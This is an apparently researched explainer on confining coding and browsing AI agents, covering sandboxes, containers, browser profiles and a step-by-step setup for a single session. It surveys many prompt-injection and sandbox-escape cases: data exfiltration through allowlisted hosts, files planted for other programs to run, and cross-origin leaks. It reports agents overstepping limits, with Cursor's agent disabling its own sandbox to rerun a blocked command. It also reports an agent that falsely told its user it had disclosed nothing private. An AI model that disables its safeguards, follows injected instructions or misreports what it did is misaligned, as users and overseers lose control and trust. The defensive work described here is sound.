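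Claude Code's limits have several exceptions. If a required component is missing, the agent runs commands without a sandbox unless the user has set it to stop. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside, usually after the user or a classifier approves. In the mode that skips permission prompts, commands can contact hosts outside the allowed list unless the user has also made the list strict. A developer who chose that mode because the sandbox was on might have an open network without knowing it.

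Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Its tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. If a developer blocks the SSH folder only in the sandbox's file settings, the file-reading tool can still open it. A permission rule against reading the folder blocks both shell commands and the file-reading tool. For unattended work, Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox runtime.

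A sandbox that restricts writes but not reads undermines the one-repository rule. Suppose a session has a token for pacman and a sandbox that lets it write only to the pacman folder. A malicious issue contains instructions to read `../billing` and include its contents in a pull request. If the agent follows them, the private code leaks even though each limit works as designed. The sandbox allows the read, GitHub accepts the token, and the calls that Invariant's rule checks all name pacman.

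Vendors leave reading open because developer tools depend on files scattered across the disk, such as compilers, package caches and settings. Wiesen reports that when his team moved Codex's commands to a separate Windows account, Windows blocked that account from reading the developer's personal folder, as it would any other user. The team deliberately restored access by adding permissions, because it expected the sandbox to read whatever the developer could. Keeping the block would have protected private projects in that folder but stopped many tools from working.

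Developers can close most of this gap themselves. Claude Code has a setting, `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`, that stops commands from reading most user files outside the project. Gemini CLI has stricter Seatbelt profiles. For Codex, OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a beta feature that lets users write a profile of allowed paths. A profile for pacman, adapted from OpenAI's example, could look like this:

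```toml
default_permissions = "pacman-only"

[permissions.pacman-only.filesystem]
":minimal" = "read"

[permissions.pacman-only.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"." = "write"
".codex" = "read"
"**/*.env" = "deny"
```

The `:minimal` line lets commands read the system files that common tools need, and nothing else outside the workspace. Inside the workspace, commands can change the code but not Codex's own settings, and they can't open `.env` files, where many projects keep passwords. The network stays off because the profile doesn't enable it. If any loaded configuration file contains `sandbox_mode`, Codex uses its older settings instead of the profile, so it is worth asking the agent to open a file in the next folder and checking that the attempt fails.

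### How much agents differ

Two 2026 studies of agents' source code give rather different impressions of how settled these designs are. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven coding agents. Codex had the most elaborate protection, with rules about commands, a second model that reviews approval requests, and operating-system sandboxes on three platforms. At the other end, the research agent mini-SWE-agent limited only each session's spending and number of steps.

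A popular coding agent may still have no sandbox. OpenCode, the dedicated coding agent with the most GitHub stars, relied only on policy rules, which check a command before it runs, usually by its text. If the rules allow a command like `npm test`, it can run any script in the project, including one an attacker has changed. A kernel-enforced sandbox would limit what that script could reach, regardless of which command started it.

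*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) lists execution isolation among the features on which thirteen open-source agents converge, whereas Barbaste and colleagues found a wide range. The choice of agents probably explains much of the difference. Rombaut excluded Claude Code because its source wasn't public, and many of the thirteen were built to solve benchmark problems, which researchers commonly run in containers. Barbaste and colleagues' result is more relevant to someone choosing an agent to install on a laptop.

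There is less evidence on how many people use any of this. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a virtual-machine sandbox for macOS, says most users of coding agents run no sandbox, but describes this as anecdotal. That would be unsurprising, since three of the four agents in the table have sandboxing off by default. Willison complains that vendors rarely document their sandboxes well enough for him to know how far to trust them, though he praises Anthropic's post as an exception.

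### When the user pastes the attack

The strongest evidence for limits that apply regardless of intent is Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, in which Claude Code sent out an employee's Amazon keys in 24 of 25 runs. Every run used the same prompt, so the result measures how reliably Claude followed that prompt, not how often employees fall for deceptive emails of this kind. Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same instructions would also have sent the keys.

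Claude Code's shell sandbox would have given only limited protection with its default settings, which would still have let the agent read the keys. Sending them to a new address would have triggered a request for approval, but the employee was expecting a series of set-up steps and might well have agreed. In the mode without prompts, the keys would have been sent without a request for approval.

Either a strict list of hosts or a rule against reading the key file would have stopped the sandboxed command. The developer would still need both, because the agent's web-fetching tool doesn't follow the sandbox's host list, and the next secret may be in a file that no rule mentions. Running the whole agent in a container that doesn't mount the home directory is simpler, because the key file doesn't exist there even if the attacker's instructions persuade the agent to look for it.

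### A set-up for one session

The following procedure applies these limits to sorting pacman's issues and fixing one bug. It works with any agent that can run in a container or a virtual machine.

1. **Make a fresh clone.** Download pacman from GitHub into an empty folder. Use an HTTPS address, because an SSH address would require a key inside the session.
2. **Start a container that mounts only this folder.** Leave out the home directory, the SSH agent (a background program that signs in with the developer's keys) and Docker's control socket. Access to that socket amounts to access to the host.
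3. **Install the project's dependencies.** Package installers need the network and often run code written by strangers, so do this before any credential enters the container.
4. **Close the network except for named hosts.** The agent needs its model provider and GitHub. Claude Code needs `api.anthropic.com`, and two more Anthropic addresses if the user signs in with an account instead of an API key.
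5. **Add one access token.** Limit it to pacman, give it only the permissions the task needs and let it expire the same day. The agent also needs a login for its model, which should be a separate key with a spending limit.
6. **Test the limits.** Ask the agent to read a file from the home directory and to contact a host that isn't on the list. Both should fail.
7. **Collect the work through a pull request.** Review it on GitHub and avoid opening the agent's folder on the host, since a hijacked session could have planted a git hook or an editor setting that runs there.
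8. **Delete everything.** Remove the container and the clone, and revoke the token without waiting for it to expire.

Closing the network after installation follows a suggestion in *Sandlock*, whose design can withdraw access once a program moves from setting up to running untrusted code. OpenAI does something similar to the fourth step when its own staff use Codex. It allows the destinations it expects, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

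Docker's tool can create a small virtual machine for a project folder with one command, but copying its quick-start instructions would weaken the fifth step. Docker's *Copilot* shows how to store the token that `gh auth token` prints, which is the developer's existing login and usually gives access to far more than one repository. The developer should store the narrow token instead, after checking that it also grants access to Copilot.

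A hijacked session in this set-up can still read pacman's public code, spend up to the limit on the model account and push a bad change to pacman. It could also steal the token, which works only for pacman and only until the developer revokes it. The attacker could also send data out through an allowed host by supplying a key to their own account on that service, though the container holds little worth sending.

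The last step should include any notes the agent keeps between sessions. Anthropic warns that an injection saved in a memory feature or a project instruction file loads again each time the agent starts. If the developer mounts the usual `.claude` folder to avoid signing in again, an attacker's text can remain there after the container is gone. The folder can also contain records of other projects, so giving the session an empty one is better.

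The set-up makes some work less convenient. A container without the developer's settings lacks their shortcuts and saved logins, and a test that needs the local database won't run until someone starts a copy inside. In Claude Code's shell sandbox, Docker commands don't work, most database clients can't connect, and git can't use SSH on macOS. Users can exempt a command from the sandbox, but it then runs with their full access. Exempting every `docker` command to make one build work would let the agent start a container that mounts the home directory, so it's safer to exempt only the exact build command and check the files it uses before each run.

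## How well does that confinement hold when tested?

Sandboxes and containers matter most after an attacker has taken control of the agent, so a test of them can start there. Daniel Commey's preprint *Names Are Not Objects* (October 2026) tests them this way, with an attacker who controls the model, the program that runs it and any code it writes. The attacker also knows the security policy and may have planted files in the project beforehand. Telling the model to ignore malicious text would be no defence, because the attacker controls the prompt too.

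### Checking the object instead of its name

Commey argues that many attacks on coding agents exploit the same weakness. A check approves a name, such as a file path or a command, and the computer then acts on something different. Suppose a policy protects `.env`, and a malicious repository contains `cert.txt`, a symlink (file pointer) to `.env`. A check that looks only at the name lets the agent read `cert.txt`, and the operating system opens `.env`, which contains the passwords.

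His system, Zero-Trust Agent Cells, runs each session in its own cell, a sandboxed process that can't open the project's files, start programs or use the network. The cell can only send signed requests to a broker, a program outside the cell. The broker works out which file, program or address a request would really affect, applies the policy to that object, and checks when it acts that it has reached the same object. Any program the broker starts, such as Python, runs in a sandbox built from the same policy.

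The broker holds sensitive requests until a person approves them. The reviewer sees the real object, so a request for `cert.txt` appears as a request to read `.env` if `cert.txt` points there. An approval works once, expires after ten minutes and becomes invalid if the object changes.

This is a reference monitor in Anderson's sense. The trusted code is 3,164 lines long, short enough for one person to read, but that count excludes the libraries it uses.

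### What got through

Commey scripted 74 attacks and ran each one against several set-ups. He planted unique secret values and checked for actual effects, such as a secret reaching a server's log or a change to a file outside the project. A set-up therefore got no credit for reporting that it had refused a request.

The tool allowlist permits only listed commands and hosts, and only file paths inside the project. The command sandbox also blocks network access for programs the agent starts and lets them write only to the project and a temporary folder, but they can still read the whole disk. The table shows how many attacks succeeded.

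| Type of attack | Attacks | No defence | Tool allowlist | Allowlist and command sandbox | Full system | Held for review by full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading or changing files | 15 | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Running programs | 21 | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| **Leaving a file for another program** | **8** | **8** | **8** | **8** | **0** | **5** |
| Using the network | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
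| Forging or replaying requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Misusing approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Bypassing the broker | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 74 | 74 | 66 | 56 | 2 | 14 |

The totals depend on which attacks Commey included, so 56 out of 74 is not an estimate of how often a command sandbox fails in practice. Eleven of the attacks target signed requests and approvals, which the simpler set-ups don't have. Another ten assume that the attacker controls the agent program itself, whereas a prompt injection normally controls only the model's instructions to that program. Without these 21, the command sandbox still fails against 35 of the remaining 53.

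The ten attacks that bypass the broker show why it matters to confine the whole agent. When Commey kept the broker but removed the cell's sandbox, all ten succeeded. The agent program could read the SSH key, open its own network connections and edit the file that recorded approvals. Claude Code's shell sandbox leaves a similar gap because it doesn't cover the agent's own file and web tools.

### Files that outlive the session

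All eight attacks that left a file for another program succeeded against the command sandbox, even though the sandbox worked as designed. It let the agent write inside the project because a coding agent needs to do that. But a sandbox restricts a process only while it runs, and the files remain afterward. The developer's own tools may later treat one of those files as an instruction and run it with the developer's full access.

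Many ordinary tools do this. A code editor can run a task when someone opens a folder, and it may run a project's copy of Python just to check its version. Git can start a helper program named in a repository's settings. Another coding agent may have hooks, which are commands it runs at set points in a session.

Commey's test simulated the developer's actions in only three of the eight attacks, by running git or the planted Python outside the sandbox. The other five used editor tasks or agent hooks, which need an interactive program. For those, the test checked only that the harmful file was where the program would look for it.

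Tests on real products fill much of this gap. In July 2026, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel of the security firm Pillar published *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, which describes seven failures in four coding tools. They report that the agent almost never had to break its sandbox. It usually only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run or load. Cursor, in the table below, is a code editor with a built-in agent, and Antigravity is Google's equivalent.

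| Class of failure | Where Pillar found it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox allows everything except a list of banned actions | Antigravity | Block everything except what the agent needs |
| Project settings contain commands that other programs run | Cursor, Antigravity | Require approval to change these files, and put the other programs under the agent's limits |
| A list of safe commands checks only the command's name | Codex | Check the whole command, including its options and side effects |
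| The agent can contact a privileged background program, such as Docker | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Cut off access unless the task needs it |

Pillar lists five of the seven failures as fixed. Google rated the two in Antigravity as less severe because an attacker would first have to get a developer to trust a malicious repository. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Google did not patch them. Pillar sells software that monitors developers' machines, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but the vendors' fixes confirm that the flaws were real.

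Commey's suite imitates ten publicly disclosed incidents, six of them from Pillar, so the two sources partly overlap. His command sandbox stopped four of the ten. The full system blocked seven and held the other three for review.

It does this with rules about specific files. The agent needs approval to write an editor task, for example, and programs it starts can't write one at all. Such a list covers only the tools its author thought of, and Commey concedes that no rule can protect some files. If a hijacked agent edits a test or a build script, the developer will run it the next time they build the project, and only a careful review of the change can catch it.

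Deleting the agent's clone, as in the set-up for pacman, removes any planted files that never reached the pull request. Files in the pull request survive, and merging it spreads them to everyone who works on the project. Reviewers should therefore check changes to editor, git and agent settings as closely as changes to the code.

### The price of a stricter system

The full system completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations, while the command sandbox completed all 46. In a separate test of complete workflows, the full system finished four of seven. It failed to set up a virtual environment (a project's private copy of Python and its packages), run a build that starts other programs, and save all edited files with a single git command. The git failure is a small nuisance, but a developer whose build won't run will probably turn the protection off.

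The delay matters much less. A request that does nothing takes a median of 4.0 ms, and starting Python takes about 26 ms instead of 8 ms. Neither would be noticeable next to the time a model takes to respond.

The 46 operations produced eight approval prompts, and a simulated reviewer accepted them all. Commey therefore has no evidence on how well a person would judge such prompts. The system also held 14 attacks for review, and these count as contained only if the reviewer refuses them. If a tired reviewer approved all 14, as many as 16 of the 74 attacks could succeed instead of 2.

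Commey also fixed eight flaws in his own system before the final run, which produced the score of 2. He found them while building the attacks and reviewing his code, and seven were the same confusion of names and objects that he had designed the system to prevent. In one, the reviewer approved reading a harmless file through a symlink, and the agent then pointed the symlink at the passwords. Commey says he kept finding new cases as he extended the suite.

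The work is also limited because one person designed both the defence and the attacks. He tested a macOS prototype on one small Python project, and his command sandbox only imitates commercial ones. He used no live model, either as an adaptive attacker or as an agent trying to complete tasks. The pattern of failures is more reliable than the totals, because Pillar found several of the same failures in products people use.

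Outside attackers also targeted Claude Code, Codex and Cursor at the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, which had a category for coding agents. The rules excluded attacks that only changed what the model said and attacks that needed an unsafe mode. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reports that contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three products, though the vendors already knew about several of those in Claude Code and Codex.

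Comparing defences is harder because researchers almost never test isolation designs and permission systems against each other on a shared benchmark, according to Rashidi's survey of 39 papers. One result in the survey supports Pillar's advice against lists of banned actions. An automated tool tested 1,709 lists of banned commands from public GitHub projects and found between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

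### Code that runs before the first prompt

When a developer opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asks whether they trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of ways a project could run code before the developer answered. In the simplest case, the project's settings file contained a hook. Claude Code read the file while starting up and ran the hook before asking the question.

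In February 2026, the security firm Check Point published *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), which describes flaws of this kind that let a malicious project run commands on the developer's machine or steal the API key billed for their use of Claude. Anthropic changed Claude Code to wait for the developer's answer before reading or running anything in the project's settings. According to Rashidi, the two listed vulnerabilities that Check Point found were fixed in versions 1.0.111 and 2.0.65.

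This repair protects a developer who answers no, but Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) showed in August that one who answers yes may still run hostile code before typing anything. Codex now makes users review each hook separately, so the researchers looked for routes that didn't need a hook. In Codex, a project's settings could define a local MCP server, which the agent started automatically. In Claude Code, the settings could change which program ran when the agent called git. Neither route needed a response from the model or approval for a command.

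Vendors and researchers disagree about what a developer's decision to trust a project should allow. In October 2026, the firm Forever Security reported weaknesses in the browsers built into five coding tools. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reports that in three of them, a single file from a malicious project could read the rest of the disk once the developer opened it. Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports because the developer would already have trusted the project. Forever's Gal Weizman replied that the tools are unusable without that trust, so everyone grants it and the prompt "provides zero protection to the user."

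Weizman is right that few developers can make the judgement the prompt requires. They would have to find every setting and file that might run, and missing one is enough to let an attacker in. Datadog advises people to treat trusting a project like running its setup script, and to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials. The pacman container is close to such an environment, since it holds only a narrow token and a limited model key.

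Forever also reports a case in which an agent removed its own limits. When Cursor's sandbox blocked a malicious command that the user had approved, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, though the attacker's web page contained no instruction to do so. The attack didn't work every time, and Cursor has since fixed the flaw. A container avoids this problem as long as the agent cannot change the container's settings from inside.

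### What an allowed address lets through

Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that can contact only approved addresses. These include Anthropic's own `api.anthropic.com`, which the product can't work without. In January 2026, two days after launch, the security firm PromptArmor used that address to steal files.

The attack began with a document containing hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account through Anthropic's file-storage service. The network filter checked only the destination, which was on the allowlist. The Decoder reports that the attack needed no human approval and also worked on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model.

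Anthropic describes this as a risk it missed, but PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* says the attack used a known flaw in Claude's code environment that Anthropic had left unresolved.

Anthropic now says that allowing an address grants every function available there, whereas it had thought of the list as a set of safe destinations. If a service offers file storage, messaging or public posting, an agent can use it to send data to anyone with an account there, even if the service's owner is reputable. For example, allowing GitHub so that an agent can fetch pacman also lets the agent write to an attacker's repository if the attacker supplies a token.

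Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that forwards requests to Anthropic only if they carry the session's own token. It therefore rejects an attacker's key even though the destination is the same. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. However, code with full control of the virtual machine might be able to disable the proxy.

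Other services need similar rules that limit the account and the function as well as the address. Commey's broker also checks the port, since one host can run several services, and rechecks the destination whenever a server redirects a request. When he removed these checks, three more attacks succeeded.

Even a precise rule can let a secret out in permitted traffic. The two attacks that beat Commey's full system sent a key to an approved address, one encoded and the other split in half, and his scanner detected neither. He suggests either tracking data from when the agent reads it until it leaves, or never giving a cell both sensitive data and a way to send it out. The second is easier for a developer to arrange, and it's the reason for keeping private repositories out of a session that needs GitHub.

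Flaws in the filters can also let data out. In October 2026, the start-up AIR showed that an agent could get past the network limits of Vercel Sandbox, a service for running code in isolation, by exploiting how the service checked servers' certificates. AIR's co-founder said that even today's standard hardened sandboxes have such flaws (Smalley, 2026, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*).

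Docker's sandboxes had a different problem. They keep real keys outside the virtual machine, where a proxy adds them to outgoing requests. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* reports that a change to a third-party agent kit (an add-on that configures an agent) could make the proxy send keys to destinations the developer had not approved. The flaw affected 13 services, including GitHub and Anthropic. Docker fixed it on 30 November 2026 in version 0.55.0, which sends each key only to its approved destinations. Anyone using Docker's tool for the pacman set-up should use that version or later.

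### What a virtual machine hides from defenders

In the Cowork and Docker cases, data leaked without anyone breaking out of the virtual machine. In May 2026, Anthropic said that across its products, widely used isolation software had proved dependable and its own custom proxy had failed. In July, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* that researchers had found a way for Cowork to reach files on the Mac it ran on, and that Anthropic had only partially mitigated the problem.

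Well-tested isolation software also needs updates. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products that run code from AI agents. The makers of the underlying isolation software generally had a patch ready on the day a privately reported flaw became public. Products built on that software took from zero to more than 471 days to adopt the patches, and the authors couldn't determine the delay for one cloud service. Someone choosing a sandbox should therefore ask how soon it adopts security fixes, as well as whether it uses a container or a virtual machine.

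A virtual machine also hides the agent from a company's security software, as happened with Cowork. Datadog recommends watching for agents that launch programs from inside a project folder, particularly before the first prompt. If the agent runs in a virtual machine, the security software can't detect or stop such a launch.

Cowork's event logs arrive too late to stop a leak, and they may not look suspicious. Anthropic warns that when malicious text steers an agent into leaking data, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. In the file-storage attack, a defender outside the virtual machine would probably have seen Cowork contacting Anthropic, as it does in normal use.

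A developer working alone loses little by giving up live monitoring, because nobody was monitoring the laptop before. A company has to decide whether stronger containment is worth more than live monitoring, though some may have no choice under their security rules.

Companies can regain some visibility by recording what crosses the boundary. Pillar recommends tracking which files an agent wrote and which outside programs later ran them, which works even if the agent wrote them from inside a virtual machine to a shared folder. Commey's broker makes a signed record before each operation and doesn't carry out the operation if it can't write the record. The record names the real file or program, so an investigator would see that the agent had asked for `.env` and not `cert.txt`. But when the broker starts a Python script, it records only the launch and the result, not each file the script reads.

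## What does a separate browser profile cut off?

A browsing agent gets most of its access from websites where its user is already logged in. Suppose a developer uses one browser for GitHub, email and online banking, and asks an agent in that browser to summarise a tutorial on an unfamiliar site. The task needs only one public page, but the agent can also open the developer's inbox because the browser is still logged in there.

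Browsers stay logged in through cookies, small pieces of data that a website gives the browser to store and send back. HTTP, the web's basic protocol, does not link a request to earlier ones, so when the developer enters a password, the site issues a session cookie that the browser attaches to later requests to that site. The site accepts any request with that cookie as the developer's, even if an agent caused it.

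A browser profile has its own cookies, saved passwords, history and other site data. A new profile has no session cookies, so an agent that uses it to open the user's inbox gets only a login page.

### How browsers keep sites apart

People can open a hostile page next to their bank because of the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one page from reading data that belongs to a different origin. An origin is the combination of scheme, host and port in a web address. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, give these examples for the page `http://www.example.com/dir/page.html`:

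| Other page | Same origin? | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| `http://www.example.com/dir/page2.html` | Yes | Only the path |
| `https://www.example.com/dir/page.html` | No | Scheme and port |
| `http://example.com/dir/page.html` | No | Host |
| `http://www.example.com:8080/dir/page.html` | No | Port |

The policy restricts scripts but not users. If a user copies an account number from the bank's site and pastes it into a form on another site, the browser allows it because the user chose to move the data.

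An agent operates the browser much as a person does, by reading pages, clicking and typing. Text it reads on one site stays in its context, where the browser's rules don't apply, and it can type that text into another site. The pacman attack worked the same way, but used an access token instead of cookies.

An agent can leak data from one site to another without an attacker. Wang and colleagues describe a page that displays another site's page inside a frame. When a user asks the agent to summarise the page and put the summary in a text box, the agent includes the framed content, which the outer site can then read. They tested five agentic browsers (browsers with a built-in agent) and six models, and found leaks between origins both in harmless use and under attack.

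Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven products in January and February 2026. They concluded that in several of them the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. They stole data across origins in ChatGPT Atlas, and found that the same attack would be possible in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet if an injection succeeded. The attack also requires the sensitive site to let other sites embed it in a frame. The researchers judged the agents in Brave, Edge and Firefox safer because those agents could do less.

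### Four zones and four violations

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, which the security firm published in January 2026, explains such attacks with a model of four trust zones:

- **Chat context:** the conversation and the agent's other local state
- **Third-party servers:** mainly the company that runs the model
- **Browsing origins:** the websites the user visits, each a separate zone with its own private data
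- **External network:** the rest of the internet, including attackers' pages

A violation occurs when a tool moves data between zones without adequate checks. Trail of Bits distinguishes four kinds.

| Violation | What moves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | Untrusted data into the chat context | The agent fetches a web page or opens a PDF |
| CTX_IN | Private data from a site into the chat context | The agent reads the user's inbox |
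| REV_CTX_IN | Data from the chat context back into a site or the browser's records | The agent logs the user in somewhere |
| CTX_OUT | Data from the chat context to the external network | The agent opens an address that contains the data |

Trail of Bits combined three of these in a cross-site leak. A user asks the agent to summarise a page that contains hidden instructions (INJECTION). The agent follows them and opens a service where the user is logged in. The browser attaches the user's cookie, and the user's name enters the context (CTX_IN). The agent then puts the name in a web address and opens it (CTX_OUT).

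In one version, that address was a made-up subdomain of Wikipedia. Before a browser opens an address, it has to look up the host name, and anyone watching unencrypted look-ups can read that name even though the page doesn't exist. A list of reputable domains would therefore not have stopped the leak.

This attack resembles cross-site request forgery (CSRF), in which a hostile page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site, such as a bank. The browser attaches the visitor's cookie, and the bank carries out the request. Both attacks use the user's login, but the firm overstates the similarity by calling them functionally identical. In CSRF, the same-origin policy normally stops the hostile page from reading the bank's reply, so the attack can change data without revealing it, whereas an agent also reads the reply.

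*The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes a closer parallel. A user asks an agent to read a page about a billing export and summarise the next steps. An attacker has injected a note into the page, claiming that an access review is holding up the work and suggesting the default positive option. A link leads to a consent page on another origin where the user is signed in. If the agent clicks "approve", it grants access that the user's task never mentioned, and the attacker doesn't need to get any data back from the agent.

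### What an empty profile stops

Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in an isolated browser that can't use the user's cookies, history or stored site data. It says this prevents both CTX_IN and REV_CTX_IN. An empty profile achieves most of that if the agent works only there. The last column below is an inference from what a profile contains, since the firm didn't rerun its attacks in an empty profile.

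| Attack by Trail of Bits | Violations | In an empty profile |
|---|---|---|
| Planting a false answer | INJECTION | Still works |
| Leaking the conversation | INJECTION, CTX_OUT | Still works |
| Leaking data from another site where the user is logged in | INJECTION, CTX_IN, CTX_OUT | Stopped |
| Leaking Instagram contacts or messages through a malicious direct message | INJECTION, CTX_OUT | Stopped, unless the user logs in to Instagram there |
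| Leaking the user's location through personalised search results | INJECTION, CTX_IN, CTX_OUT | Narrowed |
| Logging the user in to the attacker's account | INJECTION, REV_CTX_IN | Confined to that profile |
| Adding illegal sites to the user's history | INJECTION, REV_CTX_IN | Confined to that profile |

A separate profile reduces the location leak because the search engine has no account to base personalised results on, but it can still estimate a location from the computer's network address. Some private pages need no cookie. For example, an office wiki may admit anyone on the office network, so an agent on that network can read it even with an empty profile.

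Logging the user in to the attacker's account is harmless until the user types something private into it, believing the account is their own. If the user deletes the browser profile after each task, the user has no chance to do this.

A separate browser profile doesn't stop an attacker from making an agent give false answers, because the attack doesn't need cookies. Trail of Bits got an agent to claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon, and to recommend a fictitious company. The danger for a developer is a tutorial that gets the agent to recommend a malicious package, since the browser profile offers no protection once the developer installs it.

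Switching to an empty browser profile also doesn't clear the conversation history. If the developer has pasted a password into the chat, or the agent read a private email earlier in the session, a hijacked agent can still send that information out. A risky task therefore needs a new session as well as a new profile.

*AgentTell* (2026) shows that an agent can reveal private information without copying any text. In one example, an agent learned from one site that its user belonged to a union, then had to register the user for an event on another site, which had a separate registration route for union members. Agents that had read the user's affiliation chose the matching route in 90.3% of sessions, although the user had asked to keep it private. In 34.5% of the sessions that leaked, the agent wrongly assured the user in its final response that it had disclosed nothing personal. Opening the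 event site in a second profile would not have prevented this, because the agent already had the information in its context.

### What a profile separates

Google's *Manage Chrome with multiple profiles* recommends profiles for keeping work and personal accounts apart. A Chrome profile is a folder inside a "user data directory", according to *User Data Directory*, a page by Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome.

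| Separate in each profile | Shared between profiles |
|---|---|
| Cookies and logged-in sessions | The agent's context and memory, if the same agent uses both |
| Saved passwords | Files on the computer, including downloads |
| History and bookmarks | The computer's network address and local network |
| Data that websites store in the browser | The running browser program |
| Permission for sites to use the camera, microphone or location | The operating-system account |

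Extensions normally belong to one profile, and Somé and Durumeric (2025), in *User Profiles*, found extension files in the profile's folder. But they also write that profiles kept in the same folder share settings such as the list of installed extensions, so this needs checking. The new profile's extensions page shows whether any extensions carried over.

If the developer signs in to the new profile with their usual Google account and turns on sync, their saved passwords may also be copied into it. Firefox is stricter and doesn't let several profiles on one device sync with the same Mozilla account, according to Mozilla's *Manage Firefox profiles*. But profiles in the same group still share a database, as documented in Mozilla's *Profiles Service*, so the separation isn't complete.

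Access to files depends more on the type of agent than on the browser profile. *Mind the Web* (2025) contrasts agents that run as browser extensions, which inherit the user's active cookies, with agents that start a clean browser, which typically have direct access to the computer's files. A developer who switches from an extension to a clean-browser agent may keep it out of their email but give it access to their local files.

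### Weaker and stronger separation

A profile lies in the middle of a range of options. This table starts with the weakest.

| Option | What it adds | What remains shared |
|---|---|---|
| Private window | Temporary cookies, which disappear when the user closes all private windows | Some stored data, such as browsing history |
| Automation context | Empty cookies and storage for each task | The browser program |
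| Profile | Its own passwords, history and settings | The browser program |
| Separate browser process and data directory | Its own running browser | Files and the operating-system account |
| Separate operating-system account | Its own files, which other ordinary accounts can't normally open | The kernel |
| Virtual machine | Its own kernel | The physical computer and usually the network |
| Remote browser | A different computer and network | Whatever the user uploads or logs in to |

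According to Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ*, private windows in Chrome (Incognito mode) save no new history or cookies to disk, but they can access some data stored earlier, including browsing history.

Automation contexts come from tools that let a program control a browser. *Isolation*, a page in the documentation for one such tool, Playwright, describes its contexts as "equivalent to incognito-like profiles". Each context has its own cookies and storage, which start empty. Playwright offers contexts mainly to keep one software test from affecting the next, but a browsing agent benefits from the same clean start.

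The options are ordered by how much an attacker has to break through, but a weaker option can suit a particular task better. An automation context disappears after use, whereas a profile keeps everything an attacker leaves there until someone deletes it. For reading one unfamiliar page, a new context is better than a profile with months of use and logins to a few sites.

A separate browser process protects more than a separate profile does when an attacker exploits a bug in the browser itself. Trail of Bits found that many agentic browsers use versions of Chromium that are weeks or months behind on security fixes. An injection could send the agent to a page that exploits an unfixed bug. If the attacker takes over the whole browser program, every profile open in it is at risk.

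Two running copies of Chrome can't share a user data directory, so giving the second copy its own directory keeps the two apart. On Linux, this command does it:

`google-chrome --user-data-dir=$HOME/agent-browser`

Both copies still run under the developer's account, so each can open the other's files once an attacker has escaped the browser's own sandbox.

### Profiles do not protect against other programs

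Browser makers say that a profile is not a security boundary against software on the same computer. Chromium's FAQ explains that Chrome can't defend itself against a program running with the user's privileges, because that program can read any data the user's account owns. The FAQ recommends separate operating-system accounts for people who share a computer. Microsoft Edge's *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't* similarly describes the encryption of saved passwords as a deterrent, not a hard boundary.

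Somé and Durumeric tested the existing protections. Firefox stores cookies unencrypted. Chromium-based browsers encrypt them, but the researchers got around the encryption. They also found that any program that can write to the user's home directory could add code to the browser, redirect its traffic or let a website use the camera. They carried out some attacks from a web page, using a Chromium feature that lets sites edit files on the user's computer. Safari resisted most of the attacks, and Tor Browser keeps almost nothing in its profile. Some vendors suggested ways to protect profiles better, while others said this was the operating system's job.

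If a coding agent and Firefox run on the same laptop, a hijacked coding session could steal the developer's logins from every browser profile, because Claude Code's and Codex's shell sandboxes allow it to read Firefox's cookie files by default. The pacman container prevents this by leaving out the home directory.

### The older advice to use two browsers

Security experts recommended a separate browser for banking long before agents existed. In *App Isolation*, Chen, Bau and colleagues (2011) investigated why this helps and whether one browser could offer the same protection.

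The researchers imagine a user with two browsers. She enters passwords for sensitive sites only in browser A, and never uses A to open other sites or addresses that came from them. She does everything else in browser B. The researchers found that this stops eight kinds of attack by one origin on another, including cross-site request forgery (CSRF). A forged request to her bank from B has no effect because B doesn't hold the bank's cookie.

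The protection depends on two properties. State isolation prevents B from accessing A's cookies, history or cached pages. Entry-point restriction makes every visit in A start from a known address, such as a bookmark, so an attacker can't choose which of the bank's pages A opens. Without this restriction, an attacker could send A to a specially written address on the bank's site, and A would attach the user's cookie to the request.

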